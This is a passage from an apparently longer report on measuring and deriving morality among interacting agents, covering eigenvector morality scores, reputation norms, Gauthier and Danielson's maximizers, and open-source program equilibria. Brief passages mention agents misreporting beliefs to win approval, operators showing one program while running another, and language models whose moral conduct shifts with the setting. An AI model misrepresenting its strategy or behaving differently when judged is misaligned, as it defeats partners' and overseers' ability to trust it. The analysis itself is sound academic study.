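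To calculate morality, we first give every agent the same score, say 1. We then compute a new score for each agent by multiplying how much it cooperated with each partner it has played by that partner's current score, and adding up the results. Cooperating with a high-scoring partner therefore counts for more than cooperating with a low-scoring one. We repeat this with the new scores until the proportions between them stop changing.

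The cooperation rates form a matrix with a row for each agent and a column for each partner. If the scores are an eigenvector of this matrix, another update multiplies them all by the same number, the eigenvalue, so their proportions don't change. The final scores are the leading eigenvector, the one with the largest eigenvalue, and calculating them doesn't require anyone to say in advance which agents are moral.

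Unlike PageRank, which gives credit to the page that receives a link, this method gives credit to the agent that cooperates, so an agent gets no direct credit for being popular. An update for 100 agents takes only about 10,000 multiplications. Getting the information is harder, because somebody has to know how every agent treated every other.

### Eigenjesus and eigenmoses

Aaronson's student Tyler Singer-Clark wrote the code and applied it to strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Morality metrics on iterated prisoner's dilemma players* (Singer-Clark, 2014) offers four measures to represent different moral views, without arguing for any one of them. The cooperation rating is the share of rounds in which a strategy cooperated. The good-partner rating is the share of games in which it cooperated at least as often as its partner. The other two, eigenjesus and eigenmoses, are eigenvector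 scores. Eigenjesus uses cooperation rates from 0 to 1, and eigenmoses rescales them to run from −1 to 1.

Axelrod's *Calculate Morality Metrics*, a page of documentation for a Python library that bears the political scientist's name, gives an example with four strategies. One always cooperates, one always defects, one plays tit for tat, and Grudger cooperates until its partner defects once, then defects for good. This is the share of rounds in which each strategy cooperated, including games against a copy of itself:

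| Strategy | With always cooperate | With always defect | With tit for tat | With Grudger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit for tat | 1 | 0.005 | 1 | 1 |
| Grudger | 1 | 0.005 | 1 | 1 |

The 0.005 is one round in 200: tit for tat and Grudger each cooperate with the defector once, at the start. The resulting scores are:

| Strategy | Cooperation rating | Good-partner rating | Eigenjesus | Eigenmoses |
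|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.37 |
| Tit for tat | 0.67 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Grudger | 0.67 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

The eigenjesus scores settle after two updates. If everyone starts with 1 credit, the first update gives 4, 0, 3.005 and 3.005. The defector has no credits, so it no longer matters how anyone treated it, and the second update gives 10.01 to each of the other three. Every further update triples their scores, so the eigenvalue is 3. By convention the squares of the scores add up to 1, so each of the three gets 1/√3, or about 0.58.

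For eigenmoses, each entry x in the matrix becomes 2x − 1. A 1 stays 1, a 0 becomes −1, and 0.005 becomes −0.99. The defector's row is now the exact opposite of the unconditional cooperator's, so if the cooperator's final score is a, the defector's is −a. Tit for tat and Grudger have identical rows and share a score t. Writing λ for the eigenvalue, the scores settle when

λa = a − a + t + t = 2t

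λt = a + 0.99a + t + t = 1.99a + 2t

Dividing the second equation by the first gives (t/a)² = t/a + 0.995, so t/a is about 1.616, close to the golden ratio, and λ is about 3.23. Making the squares add up to 1 gives a = 0.37 and t = 0.60.

The change of sign reflects a moral disagreement about whether an agent should punish bad partners. Under eigenjesus, defecting never earns more than cooperating would have, so an agent has no duty to punish. Under eigenmoses, an agent gains credit by defecting on a partner with a negative score, because the product of two negatives is positive, and loses credit by cooperating with that partner. The unconditional cooperator falls below tit for tat because it kept helping the defector. Aaronson's example is a woman who knowingly marries an unrepentant armed robber. Some would praise her for loving him anyway, and others would blame her for making his way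 of life easier.

With negative scores, the calculation may also never settle. Suppose that two agents always defect and each starts with 1 credit. After one update, both have negative scores because they defected on agents in good standing. After the next, both have positive scores because they defected on agents in bad standing, and the signs keep alternating. Even when the scores settle, reversing every sign gives another solution to the same equations, in which the defector is good and tit for tat is bad. We avoid this solution in the four-player example only because everyone starts with positive credits.

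Singer-Clark also ran a larger tournament with many variants of tit for tat, a random player and several more elaborate strategies. Aaronson reports that the unconditional cooperator had the highest eigenjesus score and the unconditional defector the lowest, as the mathematics guarantees. Tit for tat ranked near the middle, below more generous versions of itself. It no longer tied for first place because it had retaliated against strategies that sometimes cooperated and so had credits. Tit for two tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, had the highest eigenmoses score. Tit for tat came sixth, and the unconditional cooperator was in the bottom half. The unconditional defector again came last, although the mathematics does not guarantee this for eigenmoses.

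These rankings fit common intuitions about the strategies fairly well, and other researchers have used the measures. For example, *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) includes them among its behavioural measures for a tournament with language models. But neither eigenvector score depends on payoffs, so eigenmoses would reward retaliation against a persistent defector even in Chicken, where retaliation hurts both agents.

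### Objections, and Aaronson's replies

Aaronson himself describes the most troubling case, in which 98% of a population are always kind to one another and always cruel to the other 2%, whom they pick out by some trivial feature such as a long nose. The 2% are kind to one another and cruel to the majority in return. Under both metrics, the majority scores as almost perfectly good and the minority as almost perfectly evil.

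For example, suppose a population of 100 is split 98 to 2. Under eigenjesus, each member of the majority gets 98 credits in the first update and each member of the minority gets 2. After three updates they have 941,192 and 8, and the minority's share eventually goes to zero. Under eigenmoses, each member of the majority ends with a score of 0.1 and each member of the minority with −0.1. A 51 to 49 split would give the same result. With 50 on each side, everyone would have the same score, and a single agent changing sides would make one camp good and the other bad.

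The computer scientist Luca Trevisan pointed out a related problem. The metrics are based only on how often each agent defected, not on who defected first, so they cannot distinguish a crime syndicate that the majority hates for its crimes from an ethnic minority that the majority hates for being different. Aaronson accepts the objection but thinks he can repair the definition by saying that a moral agent starts defecting only against agents it has good reason to believe are immoral. Under this definition, someone who shuns a stranger for their looks acts badly even if the stranger turns out to be immoral.

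This would count the 98% as immoral, since a long nose is no reason to think someone immoral, but not the 2%, provided that they defect only in retaliation. If both groups defect in the very first round, however, neither is retaliating, and the verdict depends entirely on what counts as a good reason, which linear algebra cannot determine. Aaronson also leaves open when an agent must forgive a reformed defector, and whether it is required or only permitted to defect on immoral agents.

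Another objection is that there are many possible metrics, and choosing one is already a moral decision. Aaronson credits this objection to the novelist and philosopher Rebecca Newberger Goldstein, who imagines Plato raising it with an engineer at Google's headquarters. Aaronson agrees that no such metric can be the ultimate ground of morality, but he replies that Google's engineers also needed some prior idea of importance to design their rankings, and the rankings were still useful enough to change the world. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because people who use a search engine can tell whether they found what they wanted, while we can check a morality score only against what we already believe. Aaronson claims only that in a tournament where agents can find out how others behave, some such metric should pick out roughly the agents we would call moral.

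Outsiders fare badly under either metric. If we add an outsider to the matrix, their row contains only zeros because they have no moves, so their score is zero. An agent therefore gains nothing by treating them well and loses nothing by harming them. If we instead counted their inactivity as defection under eigenmoses, agents could even earn credit for harming them.

The metrics also don't measure motives, so an agent that cooperates with good partners because it values them gets the same score as one that does so because they are the most profitable. Aaronson notes that the programs in the tournament didn't know that they would be graded on morality or that they were maximising a payoff. Morality and payoff maximisation are both interpretations that we put on a record of moves.

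### Measures that do not depend on the other players

In *Reactive means in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Molnar, Hammond and Fu (2023) argue that the most serious fault of the eigenvector scores is that an agent's morality depends on which other agents it interacts with. They propose four measures for "reactive" strategies, which respond only to the partner's last move. Apart from its first move, a reactive strategy is defined by the probability x that it cooperates after the partner cooperates and the probability y that it cooperates after the partner defects. For tit for tat, x is 1 and y is 0. The opposite strategy, which they call the Bully, defects after the partner cooperates and cooperates after the partner defects.

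The four measures are:

- Cooperation, the share of rounds in which the agent cooperates in the long run.
- Niceness, the chance that after a round of mutual cooperation the partner will defect before the agent does. If x′ is the partner's probability of cooperating after cooperation, this is x(1 − x′)/(1 − xx′).
- Responsiveness, x − y, or how much better the agent treats partners that cooperate.
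- Reciprocity, the chance that the agent's move matches its partner's previous one.

Molnar and colleagues then average each measure over every possible reactive partner, with equal weight. The table shows the results of their formulas for four strategies, using this report's payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken.

| Strategy | Cooperation | Niceness | Responsiveness | Reciprocity | Average payoff, prisoner's dilemma | Average payoff, Chicken |
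|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| Tit for tat | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.19 | 2.08 |
| Bully | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 2.31 | 2.42 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 3.00 | 2.50 |

Across all reactive strategies, all four measures correlate negatively with payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, the correlation is −0.99 for cooperation, −0.72 for niceness, and −0.07 for both responsiveness and reciprocity. In Chicken, it is −0.81 for cooperation, −0.88 for niceness, and −0.51 for both responsiveness and reciprocity.

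This result depends heavily on the choice of partners, so it doesn't show that moral behaviour generally lowers an agent's score. For every partner that rewards cooperation, the full set contains another that exploits it to the same degree, so partners cooperate about half the time on average, whatever the agent does. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating with these partners scores an average of 1.5 a round and defecting scores 3, so the less a strategy cooperates, the better it does. Among partners that all play tit for tat, an agent would score 3 a round by cooperating and little more than 1 by always defecting. Reciprocating lowers an agent's score more in Chicken because the best reply to each move is the opposite move.

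The measures clearly describe a strategy's character, and they don't classify a persecuted minority as wicked. But they are independent of the actual population only because Molnar and colleagues replaced it with an imaginary one. The researchers acknowledge that one could use a different mix of partners. A designer who did so might well find that the same moral qualities were advantageous.

### Reputation and the rules for judging others

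Singer-Clark's strategies had no information about how their partners treated anyone else, so none of them could have deliberately followed Aaronson's definition. Agents can follow it under indirect reciprocity, where they treat others according to how those others treated third parties. Sigmund explains in *The basis of morality* (2015) that the biologist Richard Alexander held that moral systems are systems of indirect reciprocity. Alexander used "moral system" to mean the standards of conduct that guide a group, which he distinguished from morality itself.

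Theorists usually study this with a donation game, a form of prisoner's dilemma in which an agent can give up c to provide another with a larger benefit b. No two agents meet twice, so tit for tat does not work. Instead, agents help unless they know the other has refused someone else. If a potential helper knows the other's record with probability q, an agent that refuses keeps c now but loses b later with probability q. It is therefore better off helping if qb > c, or q > c/b. If c is 1 and b is 3, potential helpers must know an agent's record more than a third of the time for helping to be worthwhile. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) gives the condition for agents that learn as γq > c/b, where γ is the weight they give to future payoffs.

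Help of this kind builds a reputation that can benefit the helper later. Alexander accepted that morality can therefore be self-serving, and thought it a mistake to assume that morality must involve sacrifice.

*The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) describes agents that must each decide both how to act towards others, given their reputations, and how to assess what others do. The simplest rule of assessment is image scoring: whoever helps is good, and whoever refuses is bad. Under this rule, an agent that refuses to help a known cheat is itself judged bad. It would do better to help everyone, but if all agents did that, no one would refuse the cheats, and cheating would spread. In the token-budget experiment, a similar rule would treat an agent that killed the job of a habitual job-killer the same as one that killed the job of an innocent researcher.

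Observers can fix this by counting a refusal as justified if the other party was bad, but they then need to know that party's reputation, which depended on the reputation of whoever it last dealt with, and so on. Aaronson resolves the same circularity with linear algebra. Reputation rules avoid it because each new judgement uses only the reputations that agents already have. This is also why they can take account of who started a conflict.

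*Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* (Peña, Garcia and Handfield, 2026) defines the four rules in the table. Each entry is the agent's new reputation.

| What the agent does | Image scoring | Stern judging | Standing | Consistent standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any agent cooperates with a good partner | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Any agent defects on a good partner | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
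| A good agent cooperates with a bad partner | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| A good agent defects on a bad partner | Bad | Good | Good | Good |
| A bad agent cooperates with a bad partner | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| A bad agent defects on a bad partner | Bad | Good | Bad | Bad |

There are 256 possible rules that use only the agent's action and the two reputations. The biologists Ohtsuki and Iwasa found that just eight of them, the "leading eight", maintain a high level of cooperation in the donation game and also resist invasion, meaning that a few agents with a different strategy would do worse than everyone else, so their strategy would not spread. All eight agree that it is good to cooperate with a good partner, bad to defect on one, and good for a good agent to defect on a bad partner. They differ on whether it is good for a good agent to cooperate with a bad partner, for a bad agent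 to cooperate with one, and for a bad agent to defect on one. Each of these three cases can be judged either way, which gives eight rules. The three rules in the table other than image scoring are among them. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) derives the same eight from a complete mathematical account of which rules are stable when agents make mistakes but share one public record.

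Peña and colleagues went beyond the donation game to test prisoner's dilemmas, Stag Hunts and versions of Chicken in which mutual cooperation gives the highest total payoff. They paired each of 65,536 assessment rules with each of 16 strategies and tested all 1,048,576 combinations on these games. A cluster of 1,024 combinations was both highly cooperative and highly stable. In all of them, agents in good standing cooperate with good partners and defect against bad ones. The assessment rule is also consistent with the strategy, meaning that when an agent's partner follows the strategy, the agent gets a good reputation if it follows the strategy too and a bad one if it doesn't. Of the leading eight, only stern judging and consistent standing meet this consistency condition.

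When mistakes are very rare, the only cooperative systems that resist invasion in all of these games also require contrition, meaning that an agent in bad standing cooperates even with a bad partner. Consistent standing is the simplest of these systems. Under stern judging, two agents in bad standing restore their reputations by defecting on each other. In some versions of Chicken, they lose so much by doing this that contrite agents can invade.

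Consistency does not establish integrity, although Peña and colleagues compare it to an absence of hypocrisy. Agents that always defect and call defection good would also be consistent. Some of the 1,024 successful systems also look harsh. In one group, which Peña and colleagues liken to honour cultures, an agent in bad standing regains its good name by defecting on whomever it meets next. Swapping the labels "good" and "bad" throughout a system changes nothing that the agents do, so we cannot tell from the mathematics alone which standing deserves to be called good.

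Still, these rules can protect an outsider in a way that tit for tat and the eigenvector scores cannot. If observers regard someone who has no moves as good, an agent that harms that person damages its own reputation, and third parties will punish it. The protection lasts only while observers regard the person as good. Under all eight rules, an agent with a bad reputation can restore it by cooperating with a good partner, who meanwhile defects on it. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means that even an agent wrongly labelled bad must accept a payoff of 0 while its partner gets 5. Someone who has no moves cannot do this, so they cannot recover from being labelled bad.

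### When observers disagree

So far, all observers have shared the same opinion of each agent. If observers form their own opinions, a single mistake can spread. Suppose Alice wrongly thinks Bob is bad. She sees Carol help him, and under stern judging she decides Carol is bad too. When Alice later refuses to help Carol, the other observers, who think Carol is good, conclude that Alice is bad.

A short calculation shows where this leads. Under stern judging, two observers who agree about the recipient of an act reach the same verdict on the agent, and two who disagree reach opposite verdicts, unless one of them makes a mistake. Suppose that everyone sees every act and each observer independently misjudges a share ε of them. If two observers currently agree about a proportion θ of agents, then after everyone has been judged again they will agree about

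½ + (1 − 2ε)²(θ − ½)

With ε at 2%, each round of judgements removes about 8% of the remaining agreement beyond chance. Observers who start in full agreement agree about only 55% of agents after 28 rounds, and eventually about half, the level expected by chance. By then, half the population considers a defector good, the same as for any other agent, and an agent no longer gains anything by cooperating.

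Standing is less fragile in this respect, since an observer counts help as good whatever it thinks of the recipient. However, Peña and colleagues found that in Stag Hunts, unconditional cooperators can invade the four leading-eight norms that approve of a good agent helping a bad one. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2023) described the stability of cooperation under private opinions as still in question, and Peña and colleagues leave the problem to future work.

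Artificial agents could avoid this problem more easily than people can by consulting a single shared record. The record's operator would have to choose the rule for assessing agents, and any error in the record would affect how everyone treated the agent concerned. Without such a record, agents must rely on what they see and what others tell them, and language models can already pass on gossip.

### Judging others by explicit moral theories

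In *Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016) designed agents that can consider why an agent acted as it did, which an observer with only two labels and two moves cannot do. Each has a theory of the good, made up of moral values and rules such as "being generous to the poor is moral". It also has a theory of the right, a ranked list of principles for reconciling these rules with what the agent wants and is able to do.

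One of their examples shows why an agent needs principles as well as a theory of the good. An agent is sheltering a fugitive when a would-be killer demands to know where the fugitive is. The agent's moral rules are to prevent murder and not to lie, and it also wants to avoid trouble. Telling the truth, lying and refusing to answer each satisfy a rule or a desire, so the theory of the good doesn't determine which to choose. The agent then applies its principles in order of rank. The first is the doctrine of double effect, which allows an act with a bad side effect only under strict conditions. Lying fails this test, and the other two options pass. The next principle is to avoid anything that a moral rule forbids, which excludes telling the truth, so the agent refuses to answer.

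An agent can use the same procedure to judge others. In a blind judgement, it works out what it would have done, given its own beliefs and theories. In a partly informed judgement, it uses something it knows about the other agent, such as that agent's beliefs, moral rules or principles, in place of its own. In a fully informed judgement, it replaces all of its own with the other agent's.

Cointe and colleagues tested this with a program about Robin Hood. Robin believes that Paul is the only poor man around, and concludes that he should give to Paul. He sees Little John give to Peter instead and judges Little John unethical. But Little John believes that Peter is poor and Paul is rich. When Robin judges him again using Little John's beliefs, he finds the same gift ethical. Neither image scoring nor an eigenvector score could have captured that difference.

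Robin's duty to Paul depends on Paul's poverty, not on how Paul has treated anyone. A theory of the good can therefore protect outsiders, including those who will never be able to return a favour, if the designer includes a rule that protects them. The designer also has to supply the rest of the theory, and two agents with different theories can condemn each other indefinitely. More information doesn't necessarily resolve this. If Robin judges another agent using all of its beliefs, rules and principles instead of his own, he can tell whether it lived up to its own code, but a ruthless agent with a ruthless code would also pass this test.

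In later work, the same researchers had each agent combine many such judgements into an image of another agent's conduct, then use that image to calculate how far to trust the other agent and cooperate accordingly. They demonstrated the method with simulated financial asset managers. The method gives a self-interested agent a reason to behave well by its partners' standards, but also a reason to misreport its beliefs. If Little John had known that Peter was rich, he could still have earned Robin's approval by claiming to believe Peter was poor.

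## Whether morality can be derived from self-interest

*Morals by agreement* (Gauthier, 1992), first published in 1986, defends the traditional view of morality as a rational, impartial constraint on the pursuit of one's own interest. A self-interested agent would do best if it could exploit others who trusted it, but the philosopher David Gauthier thinks this is rarely possible, because others can often tell what kind of agent they are dealing with. If he is right, even an agent that cares only about its own payoff has a reason to be trustworthy and not merely to seem so.

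### Gauthier's constrained maximizer

Gauthier compares two kinds of agent. A straightforward maximizer always chooses the move with the highest payoff for itself, so it defects in a single prisoner's dilemma. A constrained maximizer joins a cooperative arrangement if it is roughly fair and the agent expects to do better than if everyone pursued their own interests separately. It defects if it expects its partner to defect, but it cooperates with a partner whose cooperation is already certain, even though defecting would raise its payoff from 3 to 5.

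Constrained maximizers do better than straightforward maximizers when all agents can see one another's dispositions. Constrained maximizers earn 3 from one another, while a straightforward maximizer earns 1 from them because they refuse to cooperate with it. Gauthier calls people translucent, however, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty.

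He compares expected payoffs for translucent agents. Let exploiting a partner be worth 1, mutual cooperation 2/3, non-cooperation 1/3 and being exploited 0. Let r be the share of constrained maximizers in the population, p the chance that two of them recognize each other and cooperate, and q the chance that a straightforward maximizer exploits a constrained maximizer.

Both kinds of agent start from the 1/3 they get without cooperation. A constrained maximizer gains another 1/3 if it meets one of its own kind and they cooperate, which has probability rp. It loses 1/3 if it meets a straightforward maximizer that exploits it, which has probability (1 − r)q. A straightforward maximizer gains 2/3 if it meets and exploits a constrained maximizer, which has probability rq. The expected payoffs are therefore

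Constrained maximizer: 1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3

Straightforward maximizer: 1/3 + 2rq/3

The first is larger when rp > (1 + r)q, or

p/q > 1 + 1/r

The table shows what this requires. The third column repeats the calculation for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, where the condition is p/q > 3/2 + 1/(2r).

| Share of constrained maximizers | p/q must exceed (Gauthier's payoffs) | p/q must exceed (5, 3, 1, 0) | Accuracy needed (Gauthier's payoffs) |
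|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly 100% | 2 | 2 | 67% |
| 50% | 3 | 2.5 | 75% |
| 10% | 11 | 6.5 | 92% |
| 1% | 101 | 51.5 | 99% |

The last column restates the condition as how often an agent must judge its partners correctly. It also accounts for a case that Gauthier's formula omits, in which one constrained maximizer mistakes another for a straightforward maximizer and exploits it. If each agent judges any partner correctly with probability a, constraint serves an agent's interests better than straightforward maximization when a > (1 + r)/(1 + 2r). Among agents that are mostly constrained, being right two times in three is enough. The first constrained maximizer in a population of straightforward maximizers has to be almost infallible, so the argument better explains why constraint might last than how it could begin.

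In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen (1994) also adds accidental exploitation to the model but still finds the argument defective. He suggests that it applies only to one rational agent entering a population of simple rule-followers. For that agent, r is already fixed. If everyone else is choosing a disposition too, r depends on their choices, and each of them is also trying to work out which disposition to choose.

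It may also be rational to acquire a disposition but not to act on it. Suppose someone pays an agent a large sum to become disposed to delete its own files whenever it hears a certain word. Taking the money may be rational, but deleting the files once the money is safe hardly seems rational. Gauthier has to explain why keeping faith with a partner who has already cooperated is different. He replies that we should assess the disposition as a whole and not each act separately, but critics find this unsatisfying.

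The gap matters less for a program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that, for a designer, a conditional strategy is an algorithm that defines a kind of player, not an intention that the player might abandon. The designer chooses the algorithm in advance, and the program runs it. But an agent that can revise its strategy after its partner has moved faces the same problem as a human.

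### Danielson's reciprocal cooperator

The philosopher Peter Danielson tested Gauthier's argument with software. His 1992 book *Artificial Morality* describes "moral robots" that outperform amoral competitors in games such as the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken. The robots are short Prolog programs that can read one another's strategies before playing a single game.

Danielson noticed that Gauthier's agent cooperates with unconditional cooperators, even though it would gain more by defecting and they would still cooperate. Danielson's reciprocal cooperator cooperates only when it must do so to secure its partner's cooperation. The legal philosopher Philipps (1994), in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, compares the two agents to merchants. Gauthier's merchant always sells at a fair price, while Danielson's does so only if the customer bargains for it.

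With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the row agent earns:

| | Unconditional cooperator | Constrained maximizer | Reciprocal cooperator | Straightforward maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained maximizer (conditional cooperator) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Straightforward maximizer | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The second and third rows differ only in the first column. A reciprocal cooperator therefore never does worse than a constrained maximizer, and does better whenever it meets a naive agent. If a rational agent should choose the disposition that yields the best outcomes, as Gauthier maintains, it should choose Danielson's reciprocal cooperation.

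Gauthier replied that such an agent would be a "moral monster". According to Philipps, Danielson could have relied on the logic of his position but instead defended the reciprocal cooperator on moral grounds, by asking what kind of society each agent would produce. He argued that straightforward maximizers survive by exploiting unconditional cooperators, so anyone who supports unconditional cooperators also helps the maximizers. Reciprocal cooperators would drive out both.

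The arithmetic supports him. Suppose agents meet at random in a population of unconditional cooperators, constrained maximizers and straightforward maximizers. From the table, the average payoff of a constrained maximizer exceeds that of a straightforward maximizer by 2(y − x), where y is the share of constrained maximizers and x the share of unconditional cooperators. So constrained maximizers do better only while they outnumber unconditional cooperators. Nothing keeps the number of unconditional cooperators down, because they earn as much as constrained maximizers when there are no straightforward maximizers. If reciprocal cooperators replace constrained maximizers, their advantage over straightforward maximizers is 2y, which is positive however many unconditional cooperators there are. They also always earn more than unconditional cooperators. Sobel (2020), in *Straight Versus Constrained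 Maximization*, argues more generally that straightforward maximization can still be the better strategy for some agents.

Even so, the monster is still monstrous. Philipps borrows Gauthier's example of a farmer who kills all the rabbits in his fields to starve the foxes. By the same reasoning, he says, a government should get rid of asylum seekers so that neo-Nazis have nobody to attack. Philipps thinks that once we picture real people in these roles, the attempt to deduce morality from rationality has obviously failed. The unconditional cooperators have wronged nobody, but they suffer all the harm from a policy that benefits the survivors.

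Philipps also doubts that Danielson's agent is more rational. He argues that haggling takes time, and cites the sociologist Max Weber on American department stores, which prospered by offering fixed low prices that customers could trust. According to Weber, the reasons for this practice were originally religious and moral.

Other agents can also respond to the reciprocal cooperator's rule. An agent that simply cooperates or defects has two options. There are four rules for responding to a partner's move, 16 for responding to a partner's rule of that kind, and 65,536 at the next level up. One of those 65,536 rules is to defect on reciprocal cooperators and cooperate with everyone else. If constrained maximizers refused to deal with reciprocal cooperators, a few reciprocal cooperators among them would earn 1 from each instead of 3, and exploitation would be advantageous only if more than half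 the population were naive. But a constrained maximizer also loses 2 points each time it refuses. Agents must be willing to accept that loss to protect the naive in this way, and Gauthier hoped to derive that willingness from self-interest. Philipps conjectures that morality and rationality can coincide only temporarily, since an agent can always move up a level and separate them again.

Danielson's agent looks even worse in Chicken. Philipps describes a sophisticated bully that exploits unconditional cooperators and simpler bullies but cooperates with agents who would retaliate. A reciprocal cooperator does the same. The only difference is that the bully gives way to a partner that always defects, as any agent in Chicken must to earn 1 instead of 0.

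### Prudence in repeated games

Danielson does not consider tit for tat moral. In his view, cooperation in a repeated game is only a mechanism of selfishness, because the agent is investing in later rounds. For the prisoner's dilemma to reveal anything about morality, an agent must cooperate in a single game, with no prospect of future gain. Gauthier agrees that someone who cooperates for the sake of reputation or future favours "exhibits no real constraint".

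The two kinds of agent would behave differently in a round that both players knew to be the last. A straightforward maximizer that had played tit for tat until then would defect, while a constrained maximizer would still cooperate if it expected its partner to.

Philipps objects to Danielson's terminology. He says that reciprocity is one of the biological roots of morality and that it would be wrong to exclude it from moral discussion, even though modern morality no longer reduces to it. The biologist Richard Alexander went further and denied that morality must involve sacrifice.

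Danielson's distinction is also less clear than it looks. His programs play only once, but each reads the other's strategy first, so a reciprocal cooperator's rule brings an immediate reward. If its rule were to defect on a constrained maximizer, the constrained maximizer would defect too. It cooperates to get cooperation in return, just as tit for tat does, though tit for tat's reward comes later. A constrained maximizer gives up a payoff and gets nothing in return only when it cooperates with an unconditional cooperator, earning 3 when it could have earned 5, and this is the only restraint that Danielson removes as irrational.

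*Gauthier and the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Kuhn, 2016) reports that some game theorists dispute that the single prisoner's dilemma is an appropriate tool for thinking about moral theory. Critics such as Ken Binmore argue that mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of the game, so a "problem of cooperation" posed in this form has no solution. On this view, Gauthier is trying to show that rational agents will cooperate in a game where, by definition, they won't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests the Stag Hunt as a better model of situations where cooperation is difficult but possible.

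The economist Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, thinks that this criticism rests on a choice of definition. He takes payoffs to record what an agent prefers when no other rational agent is involved. Such preferences don't logically determine what the agent will do in a game, so one can claim without contradiction that rational players can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. The claim may still be false, but critics have to argue against it rather than rule it out by definition.

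Sugden also suggests how a constrained maximizer might reason. For example, two footballers might each have to go left or right without time to communicate. If both go left, they have a 10% chance of scoring. If both go right, the chance is 11%, and otherwise they have no chance. Going right seems obvious, but a player who asks "What should I do, given what my teammate will do?" gets no answer, because it depends on the teammate, who is asking the same question. If the player asks "What should we do?" instead, the answer is immediately clear: both should go right. Sugden calls this team reasoning, and regards constrained maximization as a version of it for agents who each want to gain something for themselves from the arrangement.

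If so, a constrained maximizer and a prudent agent answer different questions when deciding what to do, even though both ultimately serve their own interests. Many people would still find the constrained maximizer's reasons disappointing. If asked why it didn't rob someone, it could only explain that a disposition to rob people would have deprived it of useful partners. Its explanation would include the victim's loss only because victims refuse to cooperate with robbers.

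### Programs that read each other

When two reciprocal cooperators meet, each cooperates only if it must do so to make the other cooperate. Each needs to know how the other will decide before it can decide. If each finds out by running the other's program, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on without end, so neither reaches a decision.

Constrained maximizers face the same regress, but Philipps thinks that they can escape it more easily. Either one can safely commit itself to cooperating, because the other will then cooperate too. A reciprocal cooperator that did this would become an unconditional cooperator, and its partner would exploit it. Reciprocal cooperators are justified in distrusting each other, because each is ready to exploit the other.

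Nigel Howard, probably the first to study such strategies systematically, avoided loops by arranging the strategies in levels, so that an agent could respond only to strategies at lower levels. He found that mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium if one agent copies its partner and the other in effect plays reciprocal cooperation. However, the agents still need a way to decide who takes which role. Danielson instead wrote approximate versions of both Gauthier's agent and his own that do cooperate with copies of themselves. Philipps proposes that two agents cooperate by default if they follow the same rule and it doesn't determine what they should do. He admits that this default is morally ambiguous, since it would serve crooks as well as honest agents.

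Game theorists and computer scientists now study these situations as open-source games. Each player submits a program, which receives the other player's program as input and outputs a move. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004.

The simplest cooperative example, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects. Two players who both submit CliqueBot each earn 3, and either would earn at most 1 by submitting anything else. But if one of them accidentally types an extra space, both programs defect. CliqueBot also defects against every program with different code, whether that program is cooperative or exploitative.

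FairBot looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Two FairBots will cooperate rather than wait for each other forever, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Under this theorem, if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If it were provable, each FairBot would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both cooperate. Each FairBot then finds the proof and cooperates. Andrew Critch later extended the theorem to programs with limited computing resources.

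Another program uses simulation instead of proofs. It cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise it simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that move. When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations must eventually reach one that cooperates outright, and every program above it copies that move. If ε is 1%, the chain is about 100 runs long on average. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player facing this program cannot gain by submitting one that sometimes defects, if ε is at most 1/3.

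These constructions solve the regress but do not settle the dispute between Gauthier and Danielson. FairBot cooperates with unconditional cooperators, as Gauthier's agent does. A variant called PrudentBot cooperates only if it can also prove that its partner would defect against an unconditional defector. It therefore cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but exploits unconditional cooperators.

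Transparency does not guarantee fairness either. Theorists have proved that program equilibria can produce any payoffs the players could reach in the original game, provided that each player gets more than the other could limit it to, which is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma. In one such equilibrium, one agent always cooperates and the other defects half the time, so they average 1.5 and 4 respectively. Either agent would do worse by leaving this arrangement, even though the first is exploited in half the games on average.

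Artificial agents, unlike people, could in principle show one another their code. But an operator may display one program and run another, and reading a language model's code and learned parameters doesn't reveal its strategy as reading FairBot's code does. A partner would have to judge the model by its behaviour. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* found that models' moral conduct varied with the story and the opponent, so a partner that relied on a test in one setting could easily misjudge the same model in another. Such mistakes would lower Gauthier's p and raise his q.

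### Codes that agents negotiate

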